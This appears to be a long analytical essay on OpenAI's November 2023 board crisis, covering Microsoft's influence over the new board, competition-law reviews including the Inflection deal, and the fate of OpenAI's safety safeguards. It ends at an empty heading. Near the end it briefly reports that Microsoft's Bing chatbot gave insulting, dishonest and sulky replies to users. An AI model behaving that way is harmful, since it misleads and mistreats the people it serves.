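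Fried and Reiter describe an earlier case in which a board lost control of the activity it was trying to stop. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

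Microsoft's offer may not fully explain the board's change of mind. Altman could have founded a company without Microsoft, and investors would have been eager to fund it. The work would then have continued outside the nonprofit, though probably after a much longer delay. Toner also had a motive to stress the offer, because losing to one of the world's largest companies is less embarrassing than losing through one's own mistakes.

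The timing supports her to some extent. The directors rejected Altman on Sunday, hours before Nadella's announcement, and accepted him about two days later. But the employee letter and Sutskever's change of sides came in the same two days, so the timing doesn't show how much the offer mattered by itself. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know of Microsoft's plan. He presumably knew by the time he signed the employee letter, which mentioned it.

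### The board's decision with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a director scores each outcome from 0 to 10 according to how well it serves the mission:

- OpenAI stays intact under a new chief executive: 8
- Altman returns under a new board: 4
- The staff leave and scatter among many employers: 3
- The staff leave together for Microsoft: 1

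If the director agrees to Altman's return, the score is 4. If the director refuses, the score is 8 if the staff stay and 3 if they leave and scatter, so the expected score depends on how likely they are to leave. With a 30% chance that they leave, it is 6.5.

| Invented situation | Chance that most staff leave | Score if they leave | Expected score from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
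| No offer from Microsoft | 30% | 3 | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Departure becomes likelier, but the staff would scatter | 70% | 3 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| Departure is no likelier, but the staff would go to Microsoft | 30% | 1 | 5.9 | Refuse |
| Departure becomes likelier and the staff would go to Microsoft | 70% | 1 | 3.1 | Take Altman back |

With these numbers, the director gives in only when both things change. If the staff would scatter, refusing makes sense until the chance of a mass departure passes 80%. If they would go to Microsoft, that threshold falls to about 57%.

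A director who preferred OpenAI's collapse to Altman's return might score the staff scattering at 5 instead of 3. No threat to quit could sway that director, because even if the staff were certain to scatter, the result would score higher than the 4 for taking Altman back. Toner's remark about destroying the company implies roughly this position. Microsoft's offer would have hurt such a director most, because it replaced an outcome worth 5 with one worth 1.

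The result depends on how bad the director thinks Altman's return would be. If the director scores it 2 instead of 4, refusing is still better in every row. The directors therefore had good reason to bargain over the terms of his return, since better terms would raise that score.

### Whether the board lost through its own mistakes

A simpler explanation is that the board handled the firing badly and would have lost with or without Microsoft. Nadella took this view at the trial, calling the episode "amateur city". He said a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", and that he could not get clear answers afterwards (Courthouse News). He suspected jealousy among OpenAI's leaders.

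Nadella was chief executive of Microsoft, a defendant, but people on the other side of the dispute support much of his criticism. Toner acknowledged that the board had consulted no investors or customers, had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, and had not looked at their personnel files. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to The Verge's live trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

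Sutskever's memo had similar faults. He relied heavily on Murati and repeated, without checking, her claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. He suggested in it that the directors talk to other people at OpenAI, but he did not know whether anybody had. Asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

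The former directors can fairly answer some of this by saying that, if they were right about Altman, warning him or his largest investor would have been risky. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" under Altman and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

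That explains why the directors kept the plan secret until Friday at noon, but not why they told the staff so little afterwards, when Altman already knew and their silence was only helping him. They could also have prepared Murati properly, or chosen an interim CEO who was certain to support them.

The board's mistakes probably did more than Microsoft to cause the revolt. Senior researchers resigned on Friday and many employees publicly backed Altman on Saturday night, before Microsoft had publicly offered them anything. Microsoft's offer explains why the directors gave in so quickly better than it explains the revolt. Without it, they could have waited to see how many people really resigned, and perhaps won some of them back with evidence.

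Even after Microsoft's offer, better preparation might have made refusing the board's better choice. If the directors had kept Murati and Sutskever on their side, many researchers would have hesitated to leave. In the invented example, reducing the chance of a mass departure from 70% to 50% raises the expected score for refusing to 4.5, so the board should still refuse.

### How staff and suppliers could overrule the board

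The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who own a large stake in a company's future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. OpenAI's founders had protected the board from ordinary shareholders, who could have done little harm anyway, but had paid the researchers and Microsoft partly in equity, and either could cripple the company. When both opposed the directors, the board had "little choice but to acquiesce". The article describes this account as partly speculation.

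The theory fits OpenAI well, but it overstates the role of profit. Researchers on ordinary salaries could also have resigned together. Equity normally discourages people from leaving, and OpenAI's staff could afford to give theirs up only because Microsoft had promised to match their compensation.

Profit also does not explain every signer's decision. Sutskever testified that his reversal was "a Hail Mary" to save OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, so the decision paid off, but this does not show why he made it.

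Fried and Reiter argue that directors who guard a company's mission can do too little, or can do too much and hurt both investors and the mission, and that OpenAI's directors did both. Most critics expect such directors to do too little because they need investors' money. Fried and Reiter doubt that the crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

They are probably right, but mainly because directors chosen by investors would have been unlikely to fire Altman. Having such directors would have avoided the crisis but given up the independent supervision that the nonprofit existed to provide. Their evidence is limited to two companies, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

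### Choosing the new directors

On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their views on possible directors. The court released an almost complete version of their text messages during Nadella's testimony, and GeekWire reported the names.

Kevin Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". He suggested Bing Gordon, a video-game industry veteran, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to both because they had links to Microsoft's AI competitors.

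Other names were received better. Scott called Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, "great". Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Brad Smith suggested two women who had worked at Disney and Netflix. Scott listed six more people and then offered, not very seriously, to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, a message Nadella disliked.

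By evening Altman was proposing a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that choosing him was "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers saw this as control. Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors while owing a duty to maximise Microsoft's profits. Altman's question supports this reading, because people usually ask whether someone can live with a choice when they need that person's agreement. The objections to Greene and Gordon also served Microsoft's interests, since a director with connections at Google or Amazon might have helped OpenAI depend less on Azure.

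Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. The outcome also gives some support to the view that the board was free to choose. Summers joined despite Smith's objection, and none of the candidates Microsoft's executives had put forward was among the first three directors, though Desmond-Hellmann joined in March 2024. There was also an ordinary reason to avoid Greene and Gordon, since Google and Amazon were building AI models that competed with OpenAI's.

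Microsoft seems to have had strong influence but no veto. Its influence came through Altman, who was texting its executives. The outgoing directors could ignore Nadella's opinion of a candidate, but they could not make Altman return under a board he refused to accept. Altman was unlikely to accept a board that Microsoft strongly opposed, because he needed its computers if he returned and its jobs if he did not. Nobody tested the limits of that influence, since Nadella did not insist on keeping Summers out.

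Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the board candidates he suggested had a safety background. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to make sure it "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

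### The settlement

The directors, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on the board. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats, and Altman regained his in March 2024. On 29 November the new board announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

These terms were a heavy defeat for the old board, but not a complete one. D'Angelo stayed, and for several months Altman answered to a board he did not sit on. The board's two new members oversaw the WilmerHale review of his firing. Altman's complaint to Microsoft's executives about the deal suggests he had wanted more.

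The directors could still win concessions because Altman wanted to return to OpenAI, and only they could reinstate him. Microsoft also had good reason to prefer a settlement, which spared it the $25 billion cost of hiring OpenAI's staff.

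## Competition law and Microsoft's later Inflection deal

Competition authorities probably could not have stopped OpenAI's staff from starting work at Microsoft in November 2023. Neither American nor EU rules clearly required Microsoft to ask permission before hiring them, and in Britain a company may complete a deal first and face an investigation afterwards. An authority could at most have made Microsoft keep the new team separate from its other businesses for some months. OpenAI's directors therefore had little reason to hope that a regulator would block the staff's threatened move to Microsoft.

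### Why hiring people usually needs no approval

In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if the acquisition may substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance, and the authorities then typically have 30 days for an initial review. The 2026 reporting threshold for most deals is $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026).

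Employees are not assets in this sense, because no company owns them. A non-exclusive licence does not normally count as an acquisition either, since the owner keeps the technology and can license it to others. A large company can therefore hire most of a start-up's team and license its models without reporting the deal. Leaving hiring alone makes sense, because people could hardly change jobs if a government had to approve each move.

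Microsoft had even less to report in OpenAI's case, because it already held a licence. It might have had more to report if its subsidiary had bought the employees' stakes in OpenAI, as AFP described. But US rules require a report on buying a stake in a limited liability company only if the buyer gets at least half of the company's profits, or half of its assets if it is dissolved.

American authorities can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, as the think tank ITIF points out in *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). But they would have had to build a case and persuade a court, and by then the staff would already have started their new jobs.

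British law is broader and covers any "enterprise", meaning all or part of a business's activities, whatever legal form the deal takes. In the leading case, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2015, the Channel Tunnel's operator had bought the ships of SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company, and a workers' cooperative had taken on many of its former crew. The court upheld a finding that this was the purchase of a business. The test is whether the buyer got more than it could have by buying equipment and hiring people separately on the open market, and whether the extra value came from the equipment and people having worked together before.

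### Britain's review of Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, 17 days after OpenAI announced Altman's return. It suspected that Microsoft had gained power over OpenAI by helping to bring him back.

British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence", which lets a company affect another's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A company with "de facto control" can determine that policy without owning a majority, and one with a "controlling interest" has full legal control. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger. During the investigation, Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The time limit for reviewing that first step had long passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

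The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November crisis. It found that the board had fired Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and that Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The authority found that Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors was "not decisive".

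The CMA's account is valuable evidence because the CMA read internal documents from both companies and had no stake in Musk's lawsuit. Its claim that Microsoft supported Altman by "temporarily hiring him" is doubtful, though, because the only source it gives for the hiring is Nadella's post on X.

The rest of the decision covers the everyday running of the partnership, on which the evidence is mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with another software company, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But that August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's own business customers. OpenAI later found new investors and other computing suppliers. The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. There had been no change of control,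 so the CMA had no power to go further.

The regulator assessed the partnership only "in its current form", relying particularly on the looser computing terms of January 2025. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. The case for de facto control would have been stronger in December 2023, when the computing terms were stricter.

Some critics suspected that the decision was political. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who called the outcome a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The government had replaced the CMA's chairman with a former Amazon executive six weeks earlier and was pressing regulators to support economic growth. But the CMA's guidance already distinguished between influencing a company's policy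 and determining it, and the facts fit influence reasonably well.

### The European and American reviews

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion faster. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so the EU's merger rules did not apply. She said the Commission would keep examining, under a different part of competition law, whether the exclusive terms between the two companies hurt competitors.

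The US Federal Trade Commission gathered information for a January 2025 report but did not rule on whether the partnership was a merger. Its staff wrote that such partnerships might do harm by limiting other firms' access to computing and skilled people, making it harder for developers to change cloud provider, or giving the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. They did not find that Microsoft had broken the law.

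All three authorities were examining a partnership in which OpenAI's staff had stayed, so none had to decide how to treat a move by the staff to Microsoft. Four months after the crisis, Microsoft made a deal with another AI company, Inflection, that came much closer to raising that question.

### The Inflection deal

Inflection AI was a Californian start-up founded in 2022 by Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who also sat on Microsoft's board. It trained its own large language models and ran a chatbot called Pi, designed to be a friendly companion. Microsoft had invested in it and lent it money. Suleyman was among those who tried to recruit OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

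On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Foo reported for Reuters that Microsoft took most of a team of 70. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, which made Copilot and other consumer products.

The fullest account of the terms is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), although the regulator removed the sums of money. There were five parts:

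- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged Inflection's existing line of credit and loosened the conditions on it.
- It lent some of the former employees back for a time to help keep Inflection's systems running.

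Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, according to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), which takes the figures from an article by three American law professors. The $650 million total was about 16% of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection. Investors received between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in. The money apparently served largely to compensate shareholders who would otherwise have been left with a company without a team.

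Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on 1 March and announced the deal 18 days later. They had already been negotiating, but the CMA withheld the dates. Eighteen days was quick for a deal with so many parts, and the pace required everyone to cooperate. The waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made its job offers.

Inflection continued to operate, though according to Haekens only two employees stayed. Sean White became chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned the company towards selling AI models to businesses. In August 2024 Inflection announced limits on free use of Pi to save computing power, and let users export their conversations.

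In July 2023, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised to have models tested before release, including by outsiders, and to protect unreleased model weights. Inflection's commitments stayed with the company when Suleyman's team, who would have carried them out, moved to Microsoft. The team still worked under the same commitments because Microsoft had made them too.

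In May 2024, two months after losing its team, Inflection signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework by February 2025 stating which risks they would consider intolerable. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including Microsoft but not Inflection. Nobody could enforce the promise, though Inflection's absence may have made little practical difference because it had largely stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

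### Why Britain treated the deal as a merger

Microsoft argued that it had not bought a business. It said that employees had each chosen to resign and accept individual offers, none of which depended on how many others accepted. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and that the licence was only meant to let the new recruits use what they knew without being sued.

The CMA rejected this in September 2024. It looked at the economic result: nearly the whole team had moved together and was continuing its work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so the people who can improve a model are "at the core" of the business. The team and its shared know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence, which strengthened the conclusion.

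The regulator also had to show that the combined companies supplied at least 25% of some product in the UK. It measured visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of visits, including 0–5% from Inflection's Pi.

That small share is also why the CMA cleared the deal after an initial investigation. Pi had struggled to gain or keep users. Competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat and thought they could copy it if customers wanted it. Removing Inflection as a competitor would therefore make no substantial difference to competition.

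The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but lost the power to review it. Inflection's sales were too small to meet the EU's thresholds, which is common when a large company hires a small start-up's team (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025). Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. All seven then withdrew their requests (European Commission, 2024). The Dutch authority, ACM, said the deal fell below its national thresholds and that it could not yet examine deals below them.

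Microsoft told Reuters that hiring talent "promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger". That is often true of a single hire, but it is less convincing here because Microsoft also paid Inflection $30 million not to sue over the loss of its staff.

### How much of this applies to OpenAI

| | Inflection, March 2024 | OpenAI, as threatened in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Most of 70 | Up to 745 |
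| Expected cost | $650 million to the company and its investors, plus employees' pay | About $25 billion, mainly for employees |
| Consent of the company losing staff | Yes, with a paid waiver | No |
| Licence | New and non-exclusive | Already held and exclusive |
| Share of UK chatbot visits, February 2024 | 0–5% | Probably most of the 60–70% combined share |

The CMA's reasoning about teams applies almost completely to Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff. If Inflection's 70 people and their know-how were an enterprise, then so were OpenAI's 745. Microsoft could have argued more convincingly than it could with Inflection that it was only hiring individuals, because it would have had no agreement with OpenAI's board. But the staff had threatened in writing to leave together, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs in one new unit. Hiring them would also have taken Microsoft from influencing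 OpenAI's work to directing most of it, the kind of change the CMA later looked for and did not find.

The CMA's finding that the Inflection deal was harmless does not carry over to Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had the leading model and the most popular chatbot, and it competed with Microsoft for business customers, so an in-depth investigation would have been very likely. Microsoft's best defence would have been that OpenAI was falling apart anyway, since the CMA compares a merger with what would have happened without it. But Microsoft's own offer had made a mass departure more likely, which would have weakened that defence.

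OpenAI's nonprofit owner would have made little difference to the merger analysis, because merger law applies to business activities regardless of who profits from them. The nonprofit's role mattered more for getting consent to the loss of the team. Inflection's investors could be paid to accept that loss, but OpenAI's directors were bound to its mission and could not agree simply in exchange for money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, might also have looked into the hiring. They could have objected if OpenAI had given its assets away, but employees who resign do not count as a charity's assets.

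Hiring OpenAI's staff would probably have fallen below the EU's merger review thresholds, as the Inflection deal did. Even the lower set of thresholds requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales above €100 million each, normally measured in the last audited year. For a deal in November 2023, that year was 2022, when OpenAI's worldwide revenue target was $100 million.

Germany could more plausibly have reviewed Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Since 2017 its law has also covered deals worth more than €400 million if the target is active enough in Germany, even when it earns very little there, and companies must wait for clearance before completing them. The German authority said in November 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger but that Inflection had done too little in Germany to qualify. ChatGPT was already widely used there by the time of Microsoft's offer. It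 is unclear whether pay promised to employees counts towards the value of a deal, so Microsoft's lawyers would have had to work out quickly whether the hiring needed clearance.

Any authority that took the case would have had trouble finding a remedy. It could not have ordered people to return to OpenAI, though it could have made Microsoft run the new team separately, stop recruiting more of OpenAI's staff, or offer the resulting models to competitors. ITIF argues that undoing such deals, or "unscrambling the eggs", is not a general problem. That is reasonable for a licence, which a court can cancel, but much less so for a research team whose old employer has collapsed.

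### The American inquiry of 2026

Amazon, Google and Meta made similar deals after Inflection. Haekens counts five between March 2024 and July 2025, including two in which Google paid $2.7 billion and $2.4 billion. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether companies should have to report such deals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In February several senators called them "de facto mergers" in a letter that Torys quotes.

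That same month, a court struck down the expanded reporting form the agencies had introduced a year earlier. They went back to a form nearly 50 years old, and the FTC (2026) said it was considering new rules whatever happened on appeal. On 25 March the FTC and DOJ published their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). They wrote that some unreported deals combining group hiring with a licence leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable", and asked whether the current rules adequately cover such deals.

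Writing a better rule will be difficult. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that group hires and non-exclusive licences are hard to define without also covering many ordinary transactions. ITIF opposes the change altogether, arguing that competition for technology workers is strong and that these deals reward people for founding start-ups. In June Ferguson was still gathering views, but told MLex (2026) that every billion-dollar deal of this kind made him "a little nervous".

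Torys reports that the European Commission is encouraging member states to refer group hires that fall below the usual merger review thresholds. But since the Illumina ruling, only countries with the power under their own laws to review such deals can refer them.

A new American rule might still not cover a case like OpenAI's, because the agencies are concerned with companies that hire a team and buy a licence in the same deal. Microsoft had bought its licence ten months before the crisis, so in November 2023 it needed only to hire the staff.

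## What would have become of OpenAI's safety governance at Microsoft

Competition authorities would have had no reason to examine what happened to OpenAI's safety rules if its staff moved to Microsoft, but some of the staff did consider it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 about signing the employee letter. Although the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, she said she signed it only because she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's people would end up there. According to Sarkariforms's account of her testimony, she thought Microsoft was even less likely to be devoted to safety.

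She had good reason to worry. Most of OpenAI's safeguards were part of the nonprofit's structure or written into its contracts, and employees who resigned could not take either with them.

### OpenAI's safeguards in November 2023

Nobody moved to Microsoft, so the last column is inference, based on the assumptions that most of the staff would have gone and that the nonprofit board would have kept control of what remained of OpenAI.

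| Safeguard | What it did | What held it in place | Would it have followed the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty to the mission | Required the board to put the mission before profit | Corporate form | No |
| OpenAI Charter | Promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that neared AGI first, and to assist it | Company policy, with the nonprofit board behind it | Only if Microsoft adopted it |
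| Profit cap | Limited investors' returns and left the excess to the nonprofit | Corporate form and investors' contracts | No |
| AGI exclusion | Kept AGI outside Microsoft's licence | Contract with Microsoft | No |
| Deployment Safety Board | Reviewed powerful models before release | Joint policy of the two companies, and executives who insisted on it | Perhaps, as a committee inside Microsoft |
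| Superalignment team | Researched how to control AI more capable than people, with a pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power | A public pledge and the team's leaders | Probably the people, but not the pledge |
| Preparedness team | Was to assess catastrophic risks from new models | Company policy | Probably the people, who had no finished rules to bring |

### The duty, the Charter and the profit cap

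The directors' duty to the mission mattered most, because it let them act against the wishes of investors, staff and their own chief executive. That duty applied only to work done inside the organisation they controlled. It would not have covered the work of an engineer who joined Microsoft, even if they kept working on the same problem with the same colleagues.

OpenAI's directors were obliged to put its mission first, but Microsoft's directors would have been free to choose whether to do so. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and Washington law does not require directors to pursue profit in every decision. They must act in what they reasonably believe to be the company's best interests, and courts rarely second-guess that judgement. Microsoft's board could therefore lawfully have held back a dangerous model for a year, but it could also have released the model.

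In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and that it worried about a race in the late stages of AGI development that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise was vague, since OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified. Still, the nonprofit board had the authority to carry it out, and no shareholders could vote the directors out for doing so.

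Microsoft could have made the same promise for its new team, but that seems unlikely, since it had just budgeted $25 billion to keep the team away from its competitors.

The Charter would also still have applied to what remained of OpenAI. If Altman's team had come close to AGI at Microsoft, OpenAI's directors would have had to consider whether the team's work was the kind of safety-conscious project that OpenAI had promised in the Charter to assist.

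OpenAI's profit cap would not have applied to anything the team built at Microsoft. If a future model had earned $500 billion in profits there, Microsoft would have kept all of it. At OpenAI, the limit set in 2023 would have capped Microsoft's return on its investment at about $92 billion, and the nonprofit would have received whatever remained after the other investors took their capped shares.

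This loss matters less for safety than it seems. The cap was supposed to weaken the incentive to take risks for enormous profits, but it never covered what Microsoft earned by selling computing power. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return, according to emails GeekWire examined. The cap mainly determined who would receive OpenAI's profits if they ever became vast.

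### Why the AGI exclusion would have lost its effect

The AGI exclusion limited Microsoft's licence, so it applied only to technology that OpenAI owned. Employees normally assign the rights in their work to their employer. Microsoft would therefore have owned whatever the team created after the move, and would have needed no licence to use it.

If the team had built AGI at Microsoft, OpenAI's directors could not have withheld it. They could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's own future models by declaring AGI, but few staff would have been left at OpenAI to build them.

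That is inferred from the published terms, and the real contracts might have complicated it. A model that reused OpenAI's training code, or that the team had built on top of GPT-4, might have remained partly OpenAI's property. OpenAI could also have sued if its contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. But the directors would then have needed a court to rule against their only supplier of computing power, whereas the exclusion as written required only their vote.

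### How the Deployment Safety Board worked in practice

The Deployment Safety Board was the one safeguard that already belonged partly to Microsoft. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. For the review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate review of any product that used the model.

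Neither company had published the thresholds. In August 2024 Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman to ask what the thresholds were and how the board reached its decisions. Lopatto reported that Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

Murati testified in her deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the review, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman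 misled OpenAI safety review*.

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. Sutskever's memo to the independent directors had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board), and a lawyer who questioned him about it called it "the Turbo matter".

Sutskever's evidence adds almost nothing to Murati's, although it seems to corroborate her. He testified that every screenshot in that section came from her and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, although at the time he thought he knew.

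The accusation therefore depends on Murati's account. She was in a good position to know what each man had told her, and she was under oath. Altman and Kwon may still have misunderstood each other, and she did not present the episode as a warning about danger. According to techyes, she testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". If her account is right, the review went ahead because she refused to take Altman's word, and a different chief technology officer might have let the model through without it.

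The Bing test in India reflects worse on Microsoft. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 there in a new version of its Bing search engine, before OpenAI had released the model or the safety board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

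It is unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told them at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from lower in the company. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

Microsoft's public statements about India changed over time:

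- In February 2023 it said that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* carried the statement.
- In its paper for the British government that autumn, it listed GPT-4 among the models the safety board had reviewed. This may well be accurate, but a reader would not have guessed that Microsoft had tried the model on the public first.
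- In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted.
- It then reversed its denial. Madhyamam places the admission after The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, but Warren and Trahan had already referred to it in August 2024.

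Campbell testified that the test carried little risk in itself but set a bad precedent. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. Microsoft also released the Bing chatbot in February 2023 after OpenAI had warned it to go slowly, according to techyes's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Within days users found that the chatbot's replies could be insulting, dishonest and sulky, and Microsoft hurriedly limited them.

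OpenAI's staff had not managed to stop Microsoft in either case, but they had at least objected as employees of a separate company. At Microsoft, they would have been objecting to their own employer. Microsoft could have kept the safety board's thresholds and paperwork, and Murati could have kept insisting that people use them. But everyone involved would ultimately have answered to Nadella, and a joint review would have become an internal one. That might have helped in one respect, because Altman would have had a boss, and by Murati's account the pressure to skip the review in the GPT-4 Turbo episode came from him.

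### The two safety teams

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would fall to 2% of OpenAI's total computing power if that total grew tenfold.

Most of the team would probably have followed the other researchers to Microsoft. Sutskever signed the employee letter, and Leike publicly called on the board to resign. But they would have lost the computing power OpenAI had pledged to them, because it was part of the capacity that Microsoft supplied to OpenAI under contract. The team would have had to ask Microsoft for a new allocation when the company was already short of computing power. Nadella might well have agreed, since he was eager to hire them. However, the pledge was not secure at OpenAI either, as the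 company disbanded the team six months after the crisis.

The Preparedness team had existed for only 22 days when the board fired Altman. OpenAI announced it on 26 October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, and asked it to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The Information reported that Madry was among the researchers who resigned on the night of the firing, so the team had lost its leader before Microsoft made any offer. OpenAI published the resulting rules as its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In November the team had no finished rule that would have let it delay a release. Its members could have written much the same policy at Microsoft, but Microsoft's executives would have decided whether to adopt it.

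### What Microsoft had in place

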